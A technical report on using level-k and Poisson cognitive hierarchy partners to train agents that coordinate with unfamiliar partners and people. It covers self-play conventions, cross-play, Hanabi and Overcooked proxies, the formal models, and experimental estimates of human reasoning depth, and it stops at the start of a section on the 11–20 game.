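# Level-k and cognitive hierarchy partners for training agents that coordinate with people

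## The problem of playing with an unfamiliar partner

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy partners are simulated teammates that researchers use to train artificial agents to work with people the agents have never met. The partners are arranged by how many steps of reasoning about the other player each one takes. Both models come from behavioral game theory, the branch of economics that studies how people play games in experiments. Machine learning researchers use them because agents that learn a cooperative task by practicing with copies of themselves become very good at it but then do badly with anyone else.

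### One score, two players

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same score, so nobody can gain at a teammate's expense. The difficulty is acting well together, often while each player sees only part of what is going on. A player's *policy* is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, based on everything it has seen and done so far. $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the average score when the first player follows policy $\pi_1$ and the second follows $\pi_2$. A *best response* to $\pi_2$ is a policy $\pi_1$ that maximizes $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. If the partner could follow any of several policies $\pi_j$, with probabilities $w_j$, a best response instead maximizes the weighted average $\sum_j w_j J(\pi_1, \pi_j)$.

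Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response by trial and error. The agent plays many games, and the training program shifts its policy toward actions that led to higher scores. During training, a partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment, like the layout of the board. To train the agent with a set of partners, the program draws one for each game. The resulting agent plays well with those partners, and how well it plays with others depends on how much they behave like one of the partners in the set.

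In *self-play*, the partner is a copy of the agent, and the two change together. This worked very well in chess and Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show why it works badly for teamwork. In the competitive game, the agent assumes a flawless opponent and takes the branch that guarantees 3 points, then gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes a flawless partner and heads for the branch worth 8, but the partner blunders and the pair gets 1, the lowest score available.

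### Ten levers

Coordination can fail even when neither player makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise.

Suppose that early in self-play, the agent's copy happens to pull the seventh lever 11% of the time and every other lever slightly less often. The agent's best response is to always pull the seventh lever, which gives an expected score of 0.11, higher than any other lever. The best response to that is also the seventh lever, so training settles there with a perfect score of 1. A second training run, with different random numbers, settles on the third lever. Agents from these two runs will score 0 together however long they play. Across many pairs of agents from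 separate runs, the average score is about 0.1, the same as for two people guessing blindly, because two runs agree one time in ten.

"Always the seventh lever" is a *convention*, a shared way of playing that works only if both partners follow it. Driving on the left is another. Conventions are fine in themselves, but agents trained through self-play develop them only with copies of themselves, so an unfamiliar partner may not know them.

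A small change to the game makes the point sharper. Let one lever pay 0.9 and leave the other nine at 1. Self-play has no use for the cheaper lever, because a copy can always match it on a better one. Two strangers who cannot tell the nine full-value levers apart can expect only 1/9, or about 0.11, from choosing among them, and should both take the 0.9. Hu and colleagues got agents to do this with a method they call other-play, which shuffles the interchangeable parts of the game between the two players during training so that no private agreement about them can survive. (Real levers have positions and scratches, and people do use such marks to find each other. The example leaves them out on purpose.)

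Two measurements expose private conventions. The self-play score is what an agent earns with a partner from its own training run. *Cross-play* tests together agents that come from separate training runs. For runs A and B, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score as the average over both seatings,

$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)\right],$$

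where the subscript gives the seat, and then average over all pairs of different runs. A large drop from self-play to cross-play means that the agents lean on agreements no outsider shares. With ten equal levers the drop is from 1 to about 0.1.

*Zero-shot coordination* means playing well with a partner the agent never met in training, with no prior agreement. Researchers also use the term for a narrower problem, in which separate parties agree only on a learning algorithm, train their agents independently, and then pair them. They usually imitate this by running one program several times with different random seeds. When Wolski and colleagues also varied the details of the code, testing other-play in a single game, the average cross-play score was almost the same between versions (4.85) as within them (4.89). People are harder to coordinate with because they have not been trained with the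 agreed algorithm.

### Hanabi

Much of the work on partner hierarchies uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for artificial agents. The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per color, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player has five cards that only their partner can see.

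On a turn a player gives a hint, discards or plays:

- A hint names one color or one rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. At least one card must match. Each hint uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- A discard throws away a card and recovers a token.
- A play puts a card on the table. If it comes next in its color, the stack grows. If it does not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

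After playing or discarding a card, the player draws a replacement. Completing a stack also brings back a token. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or when every player has had one more turn after the deck runs out. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0, but in some studies it keeps its points, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

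Hanabi is designed to make hints scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, while naming the color and rank of 25 cards one card at a time would take 50. A hint can point at several cards, which helps, but a good team still has to get more information from a hint than its literal content.

In the first turns of a Hanabi game, before any card has been played, Ann tells Ben that his second card, and only that one, is green. *Grounded information* is what a message or action reveals by the rules of the game alone, without any convention, and here it is just the color. Three of the ten green cards are 1s and only a 1 can start a stack, so if Ann holds no green cards herself, Ben's card is playable with probability 3/10. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a convention in which players name a color only if the card is playable.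 Under that convention, the same hint tells Ben that he can play the card without risk. But if Ann is a stranger who follows a different convention, and she gave the hint because the card is the only green 5 and she wanted Ben to keep it, playing it loses a life and makes a perfect score impossible.

This can be measured in real games. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each card that people played was to fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. In 425 Hanabi games from the site hanab.live, plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than these calculations predicted. Conventions are the natural explanation, though a partner who tends to point at playable cards would produce a gap too. The site's community also publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the gap is probably smaller among casual players.

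Artificial agents can show the same pattern. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied agents on the fifth level of a hierarchy whose level 0 moves at random. When these agents played a card immediately after a color hint on it, 41.1% of the plays would be expected to fail based on the hint's literal content alone, but only 0.8% did. The gap between expected and actual failure rates was almost exactly the same for people in that situation.

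People can understand some of a hint's extra meanings without being taught. Bard and colleagues observe that complete beginners, in their first game, will play a card they know only partly, because they assume their partner had a reason for pointing at it. But in one pairing of self-play agents that Hu and colleagues examined in 2020, an agent named a certain color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner, from a different training run, took the hint as an instruction to play the second. The partner could not have worked out the intended meaning by reasoning about the agent's intentions. Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other runs.

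The same team then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and had each play one game with a strong self-play agent and one with an other-play agent. Teams kept their points after losing their third life. They averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. The self-play agent had scored well in cross-play, at 20.99, with agents that differed from it only in their random numbers, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

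### Overcooked and human proxies

The other common test is Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and serve it for a joint reward of 20. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the problem is to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

Conventions also appear here in how agents move. In a ring-shaped kitchen, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents stick to one direction around the ring and keep colliding with people, who had no preferred direction, until the people gave way.

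Tests with people are slow and expensive, so most studies instead use a *human proxy*, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen, split the recordings in half, and fitted one imitation model to each half. They trained an agent with the first model as its partner and tested it with the second. The agent did far better than self-play agents, which scored much lower with the proxy than with copies of themselves. Tests with sixty people gave the same ranking overall, but the effect was weaker. The researchers suspected that people learn to work around a peculiar partner, which their proxy could not do. If so, such a proxy makes self-play look somewhat worse than it is.

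Hanabi proxies are trained on far more data. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live. Models trained only by imitation were brittle, scoring zero in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves, so the team trained them further by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from human style. The finished proxies average 22.76 points with each other, and a self-play agent averages 10.16 with them. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, built an earlier proxy from 208,974 games on a different site, Board Game Arena. Each proxy represents the players whose games it was trained on, so an agent's score with one is little evidence of its score with the other.

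### Ordering partners by depth

If copies make poor training partners, the usual remedy, as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes it, is a varied population of partners, broad enough to cover what new human players might do. But variety alone may not be enough. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a Hanabi agent with 144 partners, taken from four stages of training in each of 36 self-play runs, and it averaged only 14.01 with their proxies. One plausible explanation is that the partners' private conventions didn't necessarily include anything a person would do.

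This report examines choosing training partners by their depth of reasoning. A level-0 player does not reason about its partner at all; in the Hanabi work of Cui and colleagues, it picks legal moves at random. Each higher level is a best response to the level just below it (the level-k model) or to a mixture of all lower levels (a cognitive hierarchy). A random player's hints carry almost only grounded information, so level 1 has no convention to learn from them, and two laboratories that start from the same level 0 should in principle build the same sequence of partners.

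People seem to reason only a few steps about each other. Fukushima and Puphal report that experiments typically find one to three steps, whereas a self-play convention can rest on any number. The levels of a short hierarchy might therefore contain something close to human play, including the beginner's inference that a hint must have been given for a reason.

The lever game is a reason for caution. Against a random level 0, every lever has an expected payoff of 0.1, so level 1 has to choose arbitrarily, and two training runs will choose differently. Hu and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2020, after hierarchies they trained in Hanabi had failed in cross-play. Cui and colleagues later got much better results by changing how they trained the levels.

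Whether the approach helps with people then depends on how many steps of reasoning people actually take and how much an agent loses by overestimating or underestimating that number. The loss can exceed the whole benefit of the extra reasoning. When Fukushima and Puphal paired a level-1 agent with a level-5 agent from their hierarchy, the two averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that a level-1 agent earns with a copy of itself.

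## Two definitions of reasoning depth

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy are models from behavioral game theory that assign a number to how many steps ahead a player thinks. They define levels 0 and 1 the same way but differ from level 2 upward. Economists developed both to describe how people play unfamiliar games, mostly ones in which all players make a single choice at the same time. The definitions also apply to Hanabi, a very different kind of game, if a policy replaces each player's choice.

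### Level-k

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) credits the level-k model to Nagel and to Stahl and Wilson. *On Players' Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995) proposed five types of player for three-by-three games. The types differ in what they believe about other players and in how reliably they find their best choice. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) used a game in which each step of reasoning leads to a different number.

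Level 0 follows a fixed policy $\pi_0$, which in most of this literature is a uniformly random choice. For every $k \geq 1$,

$$\pi_k \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_{k-1}).$$

This rule assumes that each player is certain of the partner's level. A level-3 player, for example, is certain that the partner is at level 2.

People differ in level, so a researcher predicting a group's behavior must also estimate the share of people at each level. The players' own beliefs do not depend on these shares. The share at level 0 is usually estimated at or near zero, and Crawford and colleagues point out that no level-0 player needs to exist, since level 0 can be just a level-1 player's crude guess about other people.

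In the economists' version, a player with several best responses breaks the tie by picking among them with equal probability, so in the game of ten equal levers, every level pulls a lever at random. Reinforcement learning has no such rule, so separately trained hierarchies can settle on different levers.

### The Poisson cognitive hierarchy

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) keeps the random level 0 and the step-by-step construction but changes the beliefs, so that a player at level $k$ expects to meet a mixture of all the levels below.

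The mixture comes from the actual spread of levels in the population, which they take to be a Poisson distribution:

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}.$$

The single parameter $\tau$ is the mean number of reasoning steps. The ratio of players at level $k$ to players at level $k-1$ is $f(k)/f(k-1) = \tau/k$, which falls as $k$ rises. Camerer and colleagues justify this decline by the limits of working memory. With $\tau = 1.5$, the value they suggest as a default, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 5% at level 4.

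A player at level $k$ doesn't believe that anyone reasons as far as level $k$ or further. The model therefore cuts the distribution off below $k$ and rescales what remains so that the weights add up to 1:

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k, \qquad g_k(h) = 0 \quad \text{for } h \geq k.$$

The player then best-responds to that mixture:

$$\pi_k \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{h=0}^{k-1} g_k(h)\, J(\pi, \pi_h).$$

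With $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player puts weight 0.4 on level 0 and 0.6 on level 1. The relative weights are correct. The only mistake is to leave out everybody at level 2 and above. (Camerer and colleagues also tried letting players recognize others at their own level. The model became harder to solve, and it fitted five data sets worse.)

Thinking further therefore makes a player's beliefs more accurate in a cognitive hierarchy but, past a certain point, less accurate in a level-k model. In a population with $\tau = 1.5$, a level-5 player in the cognitive hierarchy overlooks only the people at level 5 or higher, who make up about 2% of the population. A level-5 player in the level-k model expects every partner to be at level 4, but fewer than 5% of people are.

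Depths measured with the two models are not interchangeable. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, fitted both to the choices that six older language models made in 15 small games, again with a random level 0. Llama 3.1 70B had the greatest mean depth of the six under level-k, at 1.13, and came third under the cognitive hierarchy, at 0.75. (They write $\lambda$ for the Poisson mean. Here $\lambda$ means something else, below.)

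### Two-thirds of the average

In Nagel's guessing game, each player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If level-0 players choose at random, their guesses average 50.

A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of it, 33.3. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-$k$ player guesses $50 \times (2/3)^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ increases.

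In the cognitive hierarchy with $\tau = 1.5$, level 1 still guesses 33.3 because level 0 is the only level below it. Level 2 expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$ and guesses 26.7. Level 3 puts weights of 0.276, 0.414 and 0.310 on levels 0, 1 and 2, expects an average of 35.9, and guesses 23.9.

| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
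|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Guesses fall more slowly in the cognitive hierarchy because its players always expect some partners to guess at random and some to take only one step. Those partners keep the expected average up, however far the player reasons. As the level rises, the player's beliefs approach the true population, whose average guess at $\tau = 1.5$ is about 33.5, so the guesses level off near two-thirds of that, or 22.3, rather than going to zero. With a much larger $\tau$, players put almost all the weight on the level just below their own, and the two models become nearly the same.

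If a laboratory draws training partners with these weights, a level-5 agent plays with a level-4 partner in only about one game in 21, and with level-0 or level-1 partners in more than half of its games. In a level-k hierarchy, a level-5 agent plays only with level-4 partners.

This arithmetic ignores the fact that a player's own number counts toward the average. In a group of 15, a level-1 player who allowed for this would guess 32.6 instead of 33, and Nagel saw no sign that people try to. With only two players, the lower number is always closer to two-thirds of the average, so a level-1 player should write 0. Because the same depth gives 33 in one game and 0 in the other, a number alone is weak evidence of how deeply a player reasoned.

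### Adding noise

People sometimes make choices that are not best responses to anything they plausibly believe, and they do so more often when the mistake is cheap. A common way to capture this is the *quantal best response*, which Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, write in its usual logit form. If $u(a)$ is the expected score of action $a$ given the player's beliefs, the player chooses $a$ with probability

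$$\frac{\exp[\lambda\, u(a)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\lambda\, u(a')]}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the precision. At $\lambda = 0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches an exact best response.

Suppose two cooks each pick a job, onions or dishes, without seeing the other's choice. They score 1 if the jobs differ and 0 if they match. A level-0 cook picks onions 60% of the time, perhaps because they are closer. A level-1 cook therefore expects to score 0.6 from dishes and 0.4 from onions. A level-1 cook who best-responds exactly always does the dishes. One with $\lambda = 5$ does them 73% of the time, and one with $\lambda = 20$ does them 98% of the time.

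Precision depends on the units of the score. If the cooks earned 20 points per success, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 would produce the same behavior as 5 does here, so a value fitted to one game needs rescaling before it can be used in another.

A modeler also has to decide whether players know that other players make random errors. In the plain level-k model that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested, players make errors but expect none from the levels below. In quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson introduced in 1994, level-2 players know that level-1 players make errors, though they may misjudge how noisy those players are. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five such models on ten sets of experiments, covering 142 two-player games, and scored each model on games left out of the fitting. Quantal level-k did best overall. This result seems a better guide than Camerer and colleagues' earlier judgment that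 noise generally improves the fit only a little, because extra parameters alone do not improve a model's score on unseen games.

Level-k and the Poisson cognitive hierarchy did about equally well on most of the data sets. Choices in one-shot games therefore give little reason to prefer either model's account of people's beliefs, even though the two models lead to very different training schedules.

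### Scores between neighboring levels

When both players receive the same score, the level-k model has a convenient property. Assume that the game is symmetric, so that $J(\pi, \sigma) = J(\sigma, \pi)$ for any two policies. (Hanabi qualifies if $J$ averages over who moves first.) Let $s_k = J(\pi_k, \pi_{k-1})$ be the score of level $k$ with the level just below it. Then

$$s_{k+1} = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_k) \;\geq\; J(\pi_{k-1}, \pi_k) = J(\pi_k, \pi_{k-1}) = s_k.$$

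Level $k+1$ is the best possible partner for level $k$. The level $k-1$ policy is one candidate, and it scores $s_k$ with level $k$, so the best candidate scores at least that much. Scores between neighboring levels therefore never fall as the levels rise. This argument relies on both partners receiving the same score, whereas in a competitive game level $k-1$ and level $k$ would earn different scores when playing each other.

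Cui and colleagues saw this pattern in Hanabi. They trained the levels one after another, starting from a random level 0. Levels 1 to 5 scored 0.03, 6.66, 17.99, 21.41 and 22.77 when each played with the level below it.

Rising scores don't guarantee that the players will end up coordinating well. If the score stops rising, so that $s_{k+1} = s_k$, then levels $k-1$ and $k$ are best responses to each other and neither can gain by changing alone, but both may still score poorly. Take the lever game in which one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are worth 1. Against a random level 0, the nine full-value levers are slightly better, so level 1 picks among them at random. Any of those nine is a best response to level 1, so level 2 also picks among them at random. The score stays at 1/9 at every later level, although both players could get 0.9 by choosing the remaining lever.

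The inequality also doesn't constrain how well two players at the same level score together. In the kitchen example, level 1 does the dishes, level 2 fetches onions, level 3 does the dishes, and so on. From level 2 upward, every player scores a perfect 1 with the level below and 0 with a copy of itself. The difference is less extreme in Hanabi, but Cui and colleagues' level-5 agents scored 16.97 with copies of themselves, almost six points lower than with level-4 agents.

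The result also gives no lower bound on the score with a stranger whose policy matches none of the levels. In the kitchen, level 3 clashes even with level 1, which belongs to the same hierarchy.

It does not extend to the cognitive hierarchy either. With $\tau = 1.5$ in the same kitchen, level 1 does the dishes and level 2 fetches onions, so together they score 1. Level 3 expects its partner to do the dishes with probability 0.52, because there are more level-1 players than level-2 players below it. It therefore fetches onions too, and scores 0 with level 2.

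And the proof requires exact best responses. Noisy players, or agents whose training stopped early, can break the pattern even in a level-k hierarchy.

### Other things called depth

Game theorists often reason by *iterated deletion of dominated strategies*, which means removing choices that can never do better than some alternative, then removing any that become dominated as a result, and so on. In the guessing game, two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 66.7, so a player can rule out anything higher. If everyone does that, players can rule out anything above 44.4, then anything above 29.6. Deletion starts from the top of the range and level-k starts from a guess about a typical player, but the two are hard to distinguish from choices in Nagel's game. For example, someone who deletes once and then treats the remaining numbers as equally likely expects an average of 33.3 and writes 22.2,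 the same number as a level-2 player.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed 16 games to separate such rules. Each player has a personal range and target, and earns more the closer their guess is to their target times their partner's guess. Suppose Ann can guess from 100 to 900 with a target of 0.7, and Ben from 100 to 500 with a target of 1.3, values like those in the paper. Assume a level-0 player guesses uniformly within their range. A level-1 Ben then expects 500 from Ann and would like to guess 650, but guesses 500 because that is his upper limit. A level-2 Ann therefore guesses 350. If Ann instead deletes Ben's dominated guesses, she rules out only those below 130. Treating the rest as equally likely, she expects 315 from Ben and guesses 220.5.

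Crawford and colleagues note that in two-person games, a level-$k$ player's choice survives $k$ rounds of deleting dominated choices, even though the player never performs any deletion. A cognitive hierarchy player's choice may not survive. The large-group guessing game gives a similar example, since the cognitive hierarchy level-4 guess of 22.8 is above 19.8, the highest number left after four rounds.

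In *equilibrium*, every player best-responds to what the others really do, so all beliefs are correct and there are no reasoning steps to count. In the guessing game, this means everyone writes 0. The ten-lever game has an equilibrium for every lever, and the concept alone gives two strangers no way to choose among them. *Quantal response equilibrium* adds noise to the responses but still assumes correct beliefs. The cognitive hierarchy drops that assumption and has players respond exactly to the beliefs they hold. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, links the two through a model in which players underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs.

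*Theory-of-mind order* is the number of nested beliefs about its partner that an agent uses. An order-0 agent ignores its partner's reasoning. Order describes how an agent thinks, while a level in a trained hierarchy is a specific policy. Two order-2 agents can behave differently if they start from different assumptions about how an unreasoning partner acts, and an agent can change its order during a game.

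That kind of revision is awkward for a level-k player. Suppose the two cooks choose jobs repeatedly and each level keeps to its rule. In the level-k model, a level-2 player is certain that the partner is at level 1 and will do the dishes. If the partner fetches onions, which the player thought impossible, the model doesn't specify how the player should update its beliefs. In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player who sees the partner fetch onions concludes that the partner is at level 0. If the partner does the dishes instead, the player lowers the weight on level 0 from 0.4 to 0.21 by Bayes' rule.

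*Interactive POMDPs* take this much further. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these after every observation, and plans accordingly. The interactive version, due to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi and laid out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), adds the other agent's mind to what the planner is uncertain about. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) gives the construction level by level for agents $i$ and $j$:

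- At level 0, agent $i$ has beliefs only about the physical state $s$.
- At level 1, agent $i$ has beliefs about $(s, b_{j,0}, \theta_j)$, where $b_{j,0}$ is what $j$ believes about the state and $\theta_j$ covers other facts about $j$'s mind, such as a goal.
- At level $\ell$, agent $i$ has beliefs about $(s, b_{j,\ell-1}, \theta_j)$, where $b_{j,\ell-1}$ is $j$'s own belief one level down.

In Hanabi, a level-1 Ann would track which cards remain in the deck and what Ben thinks he is holding. A level-2 Ann would track what Ben thinks she believes about her own cards. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), the model of Ben includes his beliefs, his possible actions, what he can observe and what he is trying to maximize. Partners can thus differ in much more than depth, but the planner has to reason through every layer during play, which takes a lot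 of computation. A trained level-k agent does most of that computation during training.

The two definitions also number their levels differently. Level 0 of an interactive POMDP is a competent planner that treats the other agent as part of the environment. If it models the other agent's actions as uniformly random, it behaves exactly like level 1 of a hierarchy whose level 0 plays at random. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes an intermediate case for environments that both agents fully observe. Its level-$k$ agent plans over many time steps against a mixture of levels 0 to $k-1$, as in a cognitive hierarchy, but its level 0 already solves a planning problem.

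*K-level policy gradients* share little with any of this except the name. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), address a problem that arises while several agents learn together. Each agent normally adjusts its policy to suit what the others are doing now, but the others adjust at the same moment, so everyone adapts to behavior that has just disappeared. Let $\theta_i$ be the numbers that define agent $i$'s current policy, $\theta_{-i}$ those of the other agents, $\eta_i$ the size of a learning step and $J_i$ agent $i$'s expected score. With $\theta^{(0)} = \theta$, the method computes

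$$\theta_i^{(k)} = \theta_i + \eta_i \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i\!\left(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}^{(k-1)}\right)$$

for $k = 1, \dots, K$, and keeps only the last result. Ordinary training is the case $K = 1$. At $K = 2$ each agent adjusts to where the others' ordinary update would take them.

Level 0 here is the agents' current behavior, which changes with every update. Each level starts from the same $\theta_i$, so even a level-10 update is only one learning step from the current policy, but in a better direction. Reddi and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft battles and simulated robots whose parts learn to move together, and two levels gave most of the benefit. The recursion runs over learning updates within one team, and it doesn't produce a set of partners of different depths that could prepare an agent for a stranger.

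## How many steps people take

In most experiments, people choose as if they take one or two steps of reasoning about the other players. Some take three, and hardly anyone takes more. These estimates are uncertain because a single choice often fits several levels, and many people play at different levels in different games. Unless noted otherwise, a level-0 player in these experiments chooses every option with equal probability.

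### Turning guesses into levels

Nagel ran ten sessions of the guessing game, each with 15 to 18 players. In four of them, with 67 players in total, the target was two-thirds of the average. The other sessions used one-half or four-thirds. The winner of each round earned 20 German marks, worth about $13 at the time.

Nagel assigned guesses to levels by drawing a band around the number that a player at each level would write. If the target is a fraction $p$ of the average, the band for level $n$ runs from $50p^{\,n+1/4}$ to $50p^{\,n-1/4}$, rounded to whole numbers. With $p = 2/3$, guesses from 30 to 37 count as level 1, 20 to 25 as level 2 and 13 to 16 as level 3. Guesses between the bands don't count toward any level.

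When the target was half or two-thirds of the average, almost half of the first-round guesses fell in the bands for one and two steps, and few fell in the gap between them. Only 6% to 10% of players went three or more steps, and nobody guessed 0, the equilibrium. The clusters moved when the target fraction changed, which is good evidence that many people started near 50 and multiplied by that fraction.

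In the two-thirds sessions, the best first-round guess was about 25, which is in the range for two steps of reasoning, so thinking further would not have helped the players. A level-5 player would have guessed 6.6, which was further from the target than most other guesses.

The other half of the guesses are harder to interpret. A person who picks a whole number at random lands in the one-step or two-step band about 14% of the time, so some of the people who seem to be reasoning may have picked at random. The bands also assume the level-k model. Someone who writes 24 counts as taking two steps, but in a cognitive hierarchy with $\tau = 1.5$, 24 is a level-3 guess, and the level-2 guess falls in the gap between two bands.

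The groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. In the two-thirds sessions, the average guess fell from between 33 and 40 in the first round to between 3 and 17 in the fourth. A guess of 7 in the last round looks like five steps if counted from 50, but the average players had just seen was now a better starting point. Two steps remained the most common depth in every round when counted from there, and Nagel concluded that people were not reasoning more deeply over time. That seems slightly too strong, because the share of players taking three or more steps rose from 19% in the second round to 33% in the fourth. Still, most of the change came from the new starting point. An agent that plays repeatedly with the same person could easily mistake this learning for deeper reasoning.

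### Estimates of tau

Camerer and colleagues fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to 24 groups of guessing-game players. For each group they chose the $\tau$ at which the model's average guess came closest to the real one. The estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median, but the individual estimates show that it is the mean.) They range from 0 to 4.9, and much of the variation depends on who was playing:

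| Group | Players | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

The German students come from Nagel's experiment. A $\tau$ of 1.1 puts a third of them at level 0, 37% at level 1 and 20% at level 2, whereas estimates based on the level-k model usually put almost nobody at level 0. The difference arises partly because $\tau$ is fitted only to the average guess, so a few people who guess 80 or 90 can lower the estimate for the whole group.

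Camerer and colleagues also fitted the model to five sets of experiments with other games, mostly small games in which each player picks a row or column of a payoff table. The 60 estimates of $\tau$ have a median of 1.55, and the middle half run from 0.98 to 2.21. The default of 1.5 comes from these estimates and is a reasonable summary of them, but some of the individual values don't measure depth. In three of the games, $\tau$ came out at 0 because many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of steps leads to, and the model could explain those choices only as random.

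People seem to take more steps when the stakes are higher. In one version of the guessing game, raising the prize from $1 to $4 per person roughly doubled the estimated number of steps, from between 2 and 2.5 to about 5. Only 14 people played for the larger prize, though, and they may have taken more steps either because they thought harder or because they expected everyone else to think harder.

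### Following one person through many games

With one choice per person, an experimenter can estimate how many people in a group are at each level but can't say much about any individual. Several studies therefore gave each person a series of games without feedback. In an early example, Stahl and Wilson (1994) had people play ten three-by-three games. About a quarter of them fitted level 1, half fitted level 2 and a quarter played the equilibrium, according to *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015).

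For their 1995 experiment, Stahl and Wilson added a "worldly" type of player, who knows the simpler types exist and responds to a mixture of them. Camerer and colleagues later built a similar idea into the cognitive hierarchy.

The clearest individual evidence comes from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 16 two-person guessing games, in which each level predicts a different guess. Of the 88 players, 43 each matched a single rule's predictions exactly in at least seven games, which cannot plausibly happen by chance because each game offered between 200 and 800 whole numbers to choose from.

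Costa-Gomes and Crawford then assigned every player to the best-fitting rule. In the 2004 working paper, the counts were:

- 43 at level 1, 20 at level 2 and 3 at level 3
- 14 who played the equilibrium
- 5 who deleted the partner's dominated guesses once and treated the rest as equally likely
- 3 who responded to the guesses that people in the experiment really made

About three-quarters of the players fit levels 1 to 3, and almost half fit level 1. For players who rarely chose the exact number a rule predicts, the assigned rule is only the closest match.

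How experimenters explain the game also affects how many steps people appear to take. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave long instructions and a test that required players to work out their own and their partners' best responses. Georganas and colleagues used some of the same games with shorter instructions and no such test. Only 14% of guesses in their data exactly matched the prediction of levels 1 to 3 or of equilibrium, compared with 49% in the original data. Teaching people about best responses probably leads some of them to reason in steps.

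Georganas and colleagues also point out that the usual fitting method is biased toward level 1. A level-1 player expects a random partner, so a small error barely lowers that player's expected payoff, and the method classifies a wide range of guesses as level 1. Level-2 and level-3 players expect one exact number from the partner, so errors lower their expected payoff more, and the method classifies a narrower range of guesses as theirs. Even in randomly generated data, level 1 would usually come out as the most common type. This makes the large share of level-1 players in other studies less convincing, but it doesn't undermine the exact matches.

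### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game in which reasoning in steps comes naturally. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

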